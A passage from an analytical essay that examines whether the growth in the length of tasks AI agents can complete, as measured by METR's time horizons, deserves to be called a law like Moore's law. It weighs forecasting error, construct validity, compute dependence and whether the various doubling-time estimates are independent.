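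Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained why errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If forecasters estimate the average from m yearly changes, the mean squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

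The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead someone extends it. The table shows typical errors as multiples of the error one year ahead with m = 5.

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 changes | From 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

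Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Allowing successive shocks to be correlated removed this discrepancy, although the researchers had chosen the strength of the correlation to match the errors. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

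They estimate that the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years of data, which implies a 148-fold fall in a decade. With the correlated shocks, a typical error in a ten-year forecast would be a factor of about three in either direction. The forecast is informative about the direction and rough size of the change, but it leaves far more uncertainty than people usually associate with the word "law".

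These tests agree, and Lafond and colleagues also found that the two rules performed similarly for 51 products. But the three studies share authors and much of their data, so together they are much weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. The technologies are not fully independent either. Farmer and Lafond note that hard drives rely on different physics from transistors, but that the two are closely connected because computers need both.

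### Trends that lasted

People remember Moore's law because it lasted, and have mostly forgotten CCD memories, which looked just as promising in 1975. Technology databases are also biased toward technologies that last. Nagy and colleagues included every suitable technology they could find, but they required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excludes any product that fails after a few months.

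Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 of their 66 technologies, among them nuclear power, crude oil and maize, because these had not improved by a statistically significant amount. That suited their question, which was about improving technologies. But they judged improvement from each technology's whole history, and a forecaster at the beginning would not have known which ones would improve. They report that their basic results did not depend much on which data they left out. Even so, the tests measure how well people can extend a trend that turned out to be real, and a forecaster with a new trend also has to consider that it may not be real.

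Suppose that there are 1,000 exponential trends and that each has a 50% chance of ending in any decade. About 31 will last five decades. Each will have an unbroken fifty-year record but still only a 50% chance of lasting a sixth. A long record is evidence that a trend will continue when some trends are more durable than others. If half of the trends had a 90% chance of surviving each decade and the other half had a 50% chance, then 95% of those that lasted five decades would be durable ones, and a survivor's chance of lasting another would be 88%. How strongly Moore's long record suggests that the trend will continue therefore depends on how many other trends there were at the start and how much their durability varied, and nobody has a full list of those trends.

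### Law of an industry or trend

The best argument for calling Moore's law a law of the chip industry is that it held through many changes. Calculators gave way to memory chips and microprocessors as the industry's leading products. Intel abandoned its main kind of memory in the 1980s, when the next generation would have required $400 million of new factories, but other companies carried on. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential as a series of overlapping S-curves, in which new techniques took over as old ones reached their limits. The growth was invariant, in Woodward's sense, under quite a wide range of changes.

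A defender of Moore's law could also state the conditions under which it holds: customers want more transistors, smaller transistors earn back the cost of the research they require, and competing companies plan for the same date. The law would then be that transistor density grows exponentially while these conditions hold. The mechanism is unusually well understood, and Moore used it in 1975 to predict a slowdown. This version can be tested, because it would be false if density stalled while all the conditions still held.

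The first reason to call Moore's law a trend is that nothing in those conditions implies a doubling time of two years rather than three, and the doubling time has already changed from one year to two and then to something longer. The rate also depends on effort, since Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest that density would have grown much more slowly without the enormous increase in research. Nobody has intervened on the whole industry to test this. The closest thing to an experiment came when voltages stopped falling, which ended the growth in clock speed within a few years while density continued to rise. Popper expected trends to behave this way when one of their conditions fails.

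Ross (2003) contrasts Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current and resistance, with "folksy rules of thumb" such as Moore's. The contrast is sound, though the phrase undersells a forecast that was roughly right for decades. The doubling of transistor counts is better called a trend, even though it has a known mechanism and lasted exceptionally long. Dennard's relation between size, voltage and power has a much stronger claim to be a law, because engineers can test it by building transistors with different sizes and voltages. It also explains why speed stopped improving while density continued to improve, which extending Moore's original line could not have shown.

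## Whether the growth in AI task length follows a law

METR's comparison with Moore's law used six years of time horizons, whereas Moore's law is based on decades of transistor counts. Even within those six years, the estimated doubling time depends on where the trend line starts.

### One data set, three doubling times

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, called the new version Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. METR published these doubling times in days, with confidence intervals for some of them:

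| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The new figure for 2019 still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

These rates lead to different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, about five doublings short of a 167-hour working month. Five doublings would take about 32 months at the first rate, 21 at the second and 14 at the third.

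Lines that start later show faster growth, which suggests that growth sped up. But a later start also leaves fewer models and a shorter period, so a single wrong estimate matters more. If a line runs only through its first and last points, and the last horizon is twice as high as it should be, correcting the error would raise the doubling time from 197 days to 214 (9%) for a line from early 2019 to late 2025. For a line from the start of 2024, the correction would raise it from 89 days to about 101 (14%). People also tend to choose the starting date after looking at the plot, which makes it easier to mistake noise for a change of pace.

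METR's confidence intervals don't cover these problems. METR calculated them by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and the agents' attempts at random, so they show how much the rate depends on the tasks. They don't account for the possibility that growth will speed up or slow down. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks of that kind were a large part of the error in forecasts of technology costs.

Changing the tasks also made the trend since 2023 steeper, because the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different trends. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but this is a weak check because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set were also in the old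 one.

METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also rejects a logistic curve, partly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve is also nearly exponential when it is far below its ceiling. The fit is therefore poor evidence that horizons will keep growing exponentially.

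### How reliable the recent horizons are

Until March 2026, the program that fitted METR's success curves mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. As a result, the horizons were too long for the strongest agents and too short for the weakest. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). The January doubling times predate this correction, so they slightly overstate the growth. On the two-point line from 2024, lowering the last horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time from 89 to about 92 days.

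The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. The set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. METR timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 public tasks. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

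The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If METR counts Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though its results are now better. Those few failures had made the curve decline more gradually, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times therefore probably include many overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

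Most of these errors affect the horizons more than their growth. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would have grown faster than the plot shows.

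METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks. Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks in the November round to extend the range. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

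### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

Each doubling covers the same distance on METR's plot. It represents the same gain in ability only if every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, as METR's formula assumes. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible rising curve, f, shared by all the systems:

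log-odds of success = a − b · f(log₂(human time))

The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty, but the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit. An agent would then need less than half a unit of extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but 3.3 units to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

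Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The finding concerns construct validity, the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. A scale such as human time should predict which tasks AI systems will fail, and a step of a given size should mean the same thing everywhere on it. On METR's tasks, human time predicts failure well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in that range means something different than it does elsewhere.

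Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and neither formula assumes it. After rescaling, their direct estimates of each system's ability, a, matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where it tracks their length poorly. Nobody knows whether the relationship between human time and AI difficulty will hold beyond 30 hours, where it could flatten or steepen again.

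### Why the hours grow exponentially

If METR's plot records steadily rising ability, the exponential growth in hours may come from how the time people need grows with task difficulty, and not from how AI improves. For example, ten tasks might take people 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 512. If an agent can do the five easiest and becomes able to do one more every seven months, the length of the longest task it can do doubles each time.

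| Months from now | Tasks solved | Longest task solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 out of 10 | 16 minutes |
| 7 | 6 out of 10 | 32 minutes |
| 14 | 7 out of 10 | 64 minutes |
| 21 | 8 out of 10 | 128 minutes |

The score rises in a straight line while the length doubles, but both columns describe the same progress. METR's real results are similar. Every agent attempts much the same tasks, so the share it solves nearly determines the logarithm of its horizon. That share has also risen roughly in a straight line, though more steeply since 2024.

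The time people need for a task may generally grow exponentially with its difficulty, with each further step multiplying the time by the same factor. A more able person also seems to need a constant fraction of the time a less able person needs. Psychologists often model the time people take on test questions this way. If this is right, a task's length depends on who does it.

Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes in the January table, and Opus 4.6's was 719 minutes in March. Treating hours as a direct measure of ability would also imply, oddly, that this 399-minute gain between successive versions was a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

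This argument doesn't show that the exponential is just an artifact of the arithmetic. METR measured the human times separately from the agents' results, and the agents' success rate could have been unrelated to them. But outside the flat stretch, the success rate falls steadily with each doubling of human time, which is an empirical finding about AI.

The usual reply is that time is the unit people care about. Employers pay for work by the hour, and a manager deciding whether to give an agent a week-long project wants to know whether it can do work of that length. Agents that progress from one-day projects to two-day ones become more useful even if their underlying ability rose only a little. That is a good reason to plot hours if hours on the tests correspond to hours of real work. But METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee unfamiliar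 with the project could do in two hours. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

Whichever unit people prefer, steady doubling of task length depends on two regularities. AI ability has to keep rising at a steady rate, and the time tasks take humans has to keep growing exponentially with their difficulty for AI.

### The scope conditions

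Anyone who calls the doubling a law has to state where it holds. METR's own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can check. To see whether the growth extended to other kinds of task, METR estimated horizons for them in July 2025, mostly from published benchmark scores.

The closest match was in other intellectual work with checkable answers. On science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, horizons were between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for agents using a computer by sight were far shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

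The idea of a time horizon did not work for questions about videos, however. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this slow decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, but that only shows that a video's length is a poor guide to how hard the questions are. Similarly, the success of OpenAI's o1 on freelance programming jobs was not significantly related to their price. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Matthias Mertens and colleagues later found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

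The study is therefore better evidence for exponential growth in general than for any particular rate. Even the evidence for exponential growth has weaknesses, because many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and when METR had only an overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks. Researchers may also choose benchmarks in areas where they expect quick progress. Self-driving, the only area METR measured without a benchmark, had the slowest growth, although one example can't show that this is typical. Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research tasks are much shorter and grow more slowly.

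The claim that AI task length doubles at a regular rate would be defensible if it covered only the best models on self-contained, checkable tasks in software and research, and put the doubling time between three and seven months. Its supporters would also have to say in advance how long the tasks can be and how much the doubling time can change before they consider the claim to have failed.

### Growth with less computing power

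We can't infer from a seven-month doubling time for horizons what would have happened if AI companies had bought half as many chips. The seven-month rule also relates horizons only to time, which no one can change. A rule that related horizons to something companies control could support both counterfactual claims and predictions about the effects of interventions.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose one based on computing power. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Two things can then raise the horizon: more compute and better algorithms. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too:

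growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) · growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equation holds once growth has settled down, which they expect to take only months. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the two effects add up to

growth of the horizon = e · (1 + λ/β) · g

where e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If e, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months.

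It is hard to tell from the history of AI whether the length of tasks that models can complete depends on compute or just on time, because OpenAI's compute and its models' task lengths both grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. The same problem made it hard to separate Wright's law, which ties falling costs to cumulative production, from Moore's law, which ties them to time.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained its models with almost the same methods but different amounts of compute, so the comparison comes close to an experiment that changes only compute. On a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute, the results fell close to straight lines with similar slopes. A single shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups,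 and for 95% after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little text for their size.

This is better evidence about a cause than another point on the plot against time. But the lines levelled off slightly at the top, there were only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They call their evidence limited.

In their model, the distinction changes forecasts by years. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If compute follows this projection, agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

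A later finding casts doubt on the assumption that compute alone limits research. METR spent several weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and estimated that the company's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

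Whitfill and colleagues had warned that their model would apply only while compute, rather than human or AI labour, was the main limit on research. If METR is right, that condition may no longer hold at Anthropic. The evidence is uncertain, because METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.3-fold to threefold and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

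*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January table, also links the growth to compute but predicts a slowdown for a different reason. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Popper asked for conditional predictions of this kind, which state the circumstances in which a trend should change.

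### How agents fail

Compute may explain why models improve without explaining why they fail at longer tasks. One proposed explanation for these failures is that longer tasks have more steps, each of which could go wrong. If an agent fails each step with probability 2% and can't recover, its chance of completing n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to 50% after about 34 steps. With a 1% failure rate, the chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps. Exponential growth in horizons would then mean that the failure rate per step was halving at regular intervals.

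The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar idea in 2025, that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it had a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. In 2026, Ord and others fitted more flexible curves and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

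Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these curves can't support that conclusion. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, which has a half-life of one hour on them, and half are easier, with a half-life of ten hours. The risk never changes within a task of either kind. But the overall success rate gives a different impression:

| Task length | Overall success | Drop from the previous hour |
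|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 56% | 22% |
| 3 hours | 47% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 12% |

The risk seems to fall because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mainly the easier ones. A different mix of tasks could produce the same overall curve even if the risk rose within every task. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which explanation is right.

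Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If the risk is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at an equally hard two-hour task. Success at the two-hour task is less likely than two one-hour successes if the risk rises during a task, and more likely if it falls.

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no good evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the risk appeared to rise. In the newer data, the results depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

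Even the older result has two possible explanations. Mistakes might build up during a task, or difficulty for AI might grow faster across tasks than the time humans need. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations, because no agent has attempted the same task at several lengths. The comparison also assumes that repeated attempts are independent once the task is fixed, and that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. Experiments that stop a task at different points, and repeat each version many times, could test the explanations directly.

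The choice between a constant risk of failure and METR's logistic curve matters more for reliable work than for the trend in the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant risk of failure implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while the logistic curve with a typical slope of 0.6 implies about 5 minutes. The two curves agree at 50%, so years of regular growth in the 50% horizon would not show which to use for a job that allows only one failure in a hundred.

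The growth in task length is therefore a trend, and it is less well understood than Moore's, which he could break down into the contributions of larger chips, finer lines and cleverer designs. The relation between compute and task length is a better candidate for a law, because developers can vary compute deliberately and measure the effect. To establish whether it is a law, researchers would need to test many more model families on longer tasks, and check whether the relation holds when AI does more of the research.

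## Whether different measures of AI progress confirm one another

METR's results alone cannot show whether AI has improved as regularly on other people's tests. In 2026 several organisations published growth rates close to METR's. If they measured those rates independently, their agreement would be good evidence that the growth is general.

### Where the four-month figure comes from

Between April and June 2026, three organisations said that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In June, Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds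 itself*.

A forecasting group, a government and a company report the same result, but at least two of them rely on METR's work. The Institute's 4.2 months is the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon, so it comes from METR's tests. The AI Futures Project measures task length in METR's way, and Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that well-known forecasts of this kind often use METR's data as well. Anthropic's source is less certain. METR publishes horizons for Anthropic's models, and unless the company has timed people on its own tasks, its figure comes from the same series.

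The three figures therefore probably come from the same set of measurements. Their agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic, because an analyst who fitted the line wrongly would probably have got a different rate. It can't reveal a fault in METR's tasks or human times, which would affect all three figures alike. Task length grows 8-fold in a year if it doubles every four months and 6.3-fold if it doubles every four and a half months. METR's own estimates vary more than that with the starting date, so the difference isn't as important as it looks.

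### The route through the Epoch Capabilities Index

Another calculation gives a doubling time of four months without mentioning METR. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024. By a rule of thumb that Naam describes, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 15 points a year correspond to three doublings, or one every four months.

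The figure of five points per doubling, however, comes from comparing ECI scores with METR's horizons for the same models. Suppose METR had found that horizons doubled only every eight months while the ECI rose by 15 points a year. The comparison would then have given ten points per doubling, and 15 points a year would have converted to 1.5 doublings a year, or one every eight months. Over the period used to fit the conversion, this method returns roughly whatever rate METR measured.

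Epoch's index does add information about later models, because Epoch can keep adding harder benchmarks, whereas METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models of 2026 properly. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, Epoch puts the rise since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, those rates give doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. They are evidence that benchmark scores kept rising at about the same pace.

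They are weaker evidence about hours. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR considered its own values unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody has checked the conversion from points to hours at that length. If task length doubled every seven points in that range instead of every five, a rise of 15 points a year would mean a doubling every 5.6 months.

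### The Institute's own cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute has also estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months from its own cybersecurity tasks. This is better evidence than the Institute's 4.2-month estimate because it doesn't depend on METR's tasks or the times METR assigned to them. For example, if METR had given its long tasks to unusually slow people, that mistake would not have affected the 4.7-month estimate.

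Both estimates still express ability as the time people need for a task, and both follow the leading models of the same few companies. METR's set includes cybersecurity tasks too, and a program can usually check the outcome of such tasks, such as whether the agent got into a protected system. If companies train their models heavily on work that can be checked this way, progress could be faster on both sets than on most other work.

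METR and the Institute also share software. In January 2026 METR moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source program that the Institute developed. To check whether this mattered, METR ran its old tasks on five models with both Inspect and its previous software. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 minutes with Inspect. Between those two models, the horizon doubled 5.0 times with the old software and 5.5 times with Inspect. The software changes the rate by about a tenth, which is too little to explain why METR and the Institute agree.

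| Estimate | Doubling time | Tasks behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 4.5 months | Probably METR's |
| UK AI Security Institute, METR's horizon | 4.2 months | METR's |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | Probably METR's |
| ECI at 15 points a year | 4 months | Many benchmarks, converted with METR's horizons |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | 4.7 months | The Institute's own |

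The table contains one estimate from METR's tasks, repeated in different forms, and a separate one for cybersecurity, so counting them as five agreeing estimates would greatly overrate the evidence. The two agree fairly well, implying that task length grows about 7-fold and 6-fold a year. They support the claim that checkable software and security tasks have a doubling time of four to five months, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

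### The speed-up of 2024

Time horizons and the ECI also both show progress speeding up. Epoch found that the best ECI scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. METR's time-horizon trend is also steeper for models released since 2024. Commentators have treated each result as confirmation of the other. The comparison here doesn't require converting between hours and points, because each series shows the acceleration by itself.

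Epoch compared the index with other measures to see whether they also sped up. Time horizons and a smaller index made only from mathematics benchmarks did, but WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, did not.

WeirdML was a fair test of whether the speed-up was general. Its slope on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is only 0.08, so it can compare models of very different ability without most of them scoring near zero or near 100%. Between April 2024 and December 2025, the frontier should have risen 25 ECI points at the new rate but only 13 at the old one. That 12-point difference raises the log-odds of success on WeirdML by about 0.95, so a model that would have scored 50% without the speed-up should have scored about 72% with it. Even a fairly noisy benchmark should show a difference that large if the speed-up were general.

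WeirdML is a single benchmark covering a narrow kind of problem, so it could easily be atypical. But the measures that did show a speedup were not independent of one another. The three that agree may all have changed in the same way at the same time.

### Whether the tests changed

From 2024 onwards, researchers published many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Around the same time, companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at such tests. If the index came to depend more on these skills, the newest models' scores would have risen faster even if their general ability had not improved any faster.

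Scores on the new benchmarks also rise more steeply with capability. Epoch's formula allows slopes to differ, but the fitting procedure pulls them towards one another, which stops sparse data from producing extreme values. Suppose a benchmark's true slope is 0.20, but the procedure sets it at 0.15. A rise in score from 20% to 80% is a change of 2.77 in log-odds. Dividing by the true slope gives a gain of 14 points in capability, but dividing by the fitted slope gives 18, which overstates the model's improvement by a third.

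The data allow a distortion of roughly this size. On average, the fitted slopes of benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, or about 2 times if the fit doesn't pull the slopes towards a common value. If the ratio of 2 is right, the index exaggerates recent gains by about a third compared with earlier ones. That would explain a good part of a 90% speed-up, but not all of it. The shift in subject matter could explain more, but nobody has measured how much.

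METR's set of tasks also combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single steps that take people seconds, while most of the others are small projects with many steps. Suppose that an agent's chance of getting a step right rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on single-step tasks rises by 5 percentage points. On tasks of 20 steps, its chance of success rises from 12% (0.9²⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰). Measured in log-odds, the gain on the longer tasks is almost twice the gain on the short ones, though the improvement in the agent is the same.

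Steady improvement would then look slow while models were mastering the single-step tasks and faster once they moved on to the projects. In METR's data, the share of tasks that the best models solve does start rising faster at around 25%, close to the point where the single-step tasks end and the projects begin. Kwa and colleagues had also found a steeper trend when they left out the single-step tasks.

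The ECI and METR trends may therefore both bend because of a shared error. The two measures use different tasks and units, but both may have tested older models less precisely than newer ones.

WeirdML fits this explanation because it is a single benchmark, with no switch to a sharper one in 2024, and it shows no bend. The mathematics index is consistent with the explanation but fits it less well. Only one of its benchmarks dates from before 2024, and that one has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the later, harder ones. The speed-up in mathematics also seems smaller than in the full index.

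### Reasons to think that progress did speed up

People write harder benchmarks when models have nearly mastered the old ones, so a burst of new tests is partly a result of rapid progress. Showing that the tests became sharper would therefore not rule out that models also began to improve faster.

The bend also had a plausible cause, since companies began to train models with much more reinforcement learning and to let them reason for longer. The timing matches only approximately, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after Epoch's estimated date for the bend. But a change of slope is hard to date to within a few months when only a handful of models define the line.

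The faster growth also continued. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, the horizon is 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian had found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so models could have passed through that range quickly without improving much. This doesn't explain the growth between the two Claude models, because both were already beyond that range. The join between single steps and projects remains a possible explanation, however. Both models were beyond the join too, so if it had made the old rate too low, we should expect a higher rate between them.

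Sales provide evidence that doesn't come from tests. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in one year, then 4.7-fold, and then at a rate equivalent to eightfold a year. Customers presumably pay more for models that do more. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how long firms take to adopt a product, and its growth kept accelerating from year to year instead of changing pace once in 2024. The revenue figures are therefore compatible with the speed-up, but they are a weak test of it.

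Researchers could separate the explanations by giving models from before and after 2024 the same set of tasks, chosen to distinguish stronger from weaker models equally well at every level of difficulty. If the bend remained, it would reflect a change in the models. Because some companies were a year or more behind the leaders, researchers could also use the existing data to check whether the bend is tied to a date or to a level of ability. If the tests caused the bend, these companies' progress should also have appeared to speed up when their models reached the same level, whatever the date and even if they had not yet switched to reasoning models. If the new training methods caused it, each company's progress should have sped up when it adopted them.

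Until someone does this, ECI and time horizons count as little more than one piece of evidence for the speed-up. Some of the speed-up is probably real, since the distortion from the slopes looks too small to explain a 90% increase and training is known to have changed. But WeirdML gives good reason to doubt that progress in general was almost twice as fast.

### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

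Companies can avoid benchmarks by counting how often AI agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) presented such data for January to July. An AI system sorted researchers' requests by how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out requests whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose, but during the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

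In November, in an update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimated how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far lower than one would expect from METR's horizons. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, while in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

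Naam calculated horizons at 80% success of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's result to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. The horizons from the ECI conversion were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, which implies about six hours and nine hours.

Part of the gap comes from what "human time" means. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster, so a task that METR calls ten hours long might take one of OpenAI's researchers an hour. Adjusting for the full factor of ten reduces the gaps to factors of about four and three. The ECI conversion may also add to the gaps, because it extends beyond the horizons that METR has measured. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours,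 only 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

The rest probably reflects the work itself, since researchers' requests are often vague, depend on other systems and have no program to check the answer. Success also varies widely between jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for running models efficiently.

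### Level and rate

A 33-fold gap in the level of the horizons does not refute METR's trend, which concerns how fast they grow. If the gap stayed constant, horizons on real work would grow at the same rate as those on benchmarks, but five doublings, or about 20 months, behind. That delay matters to anyone planning to hand work to agents.

Naam makes a separate claim that would affect the rate. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check for a slightly longer period. Suppose that tasks of two to four hours typically take 170 minutes and those of four to eight hours 339 minutes, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. A logistic curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

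| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
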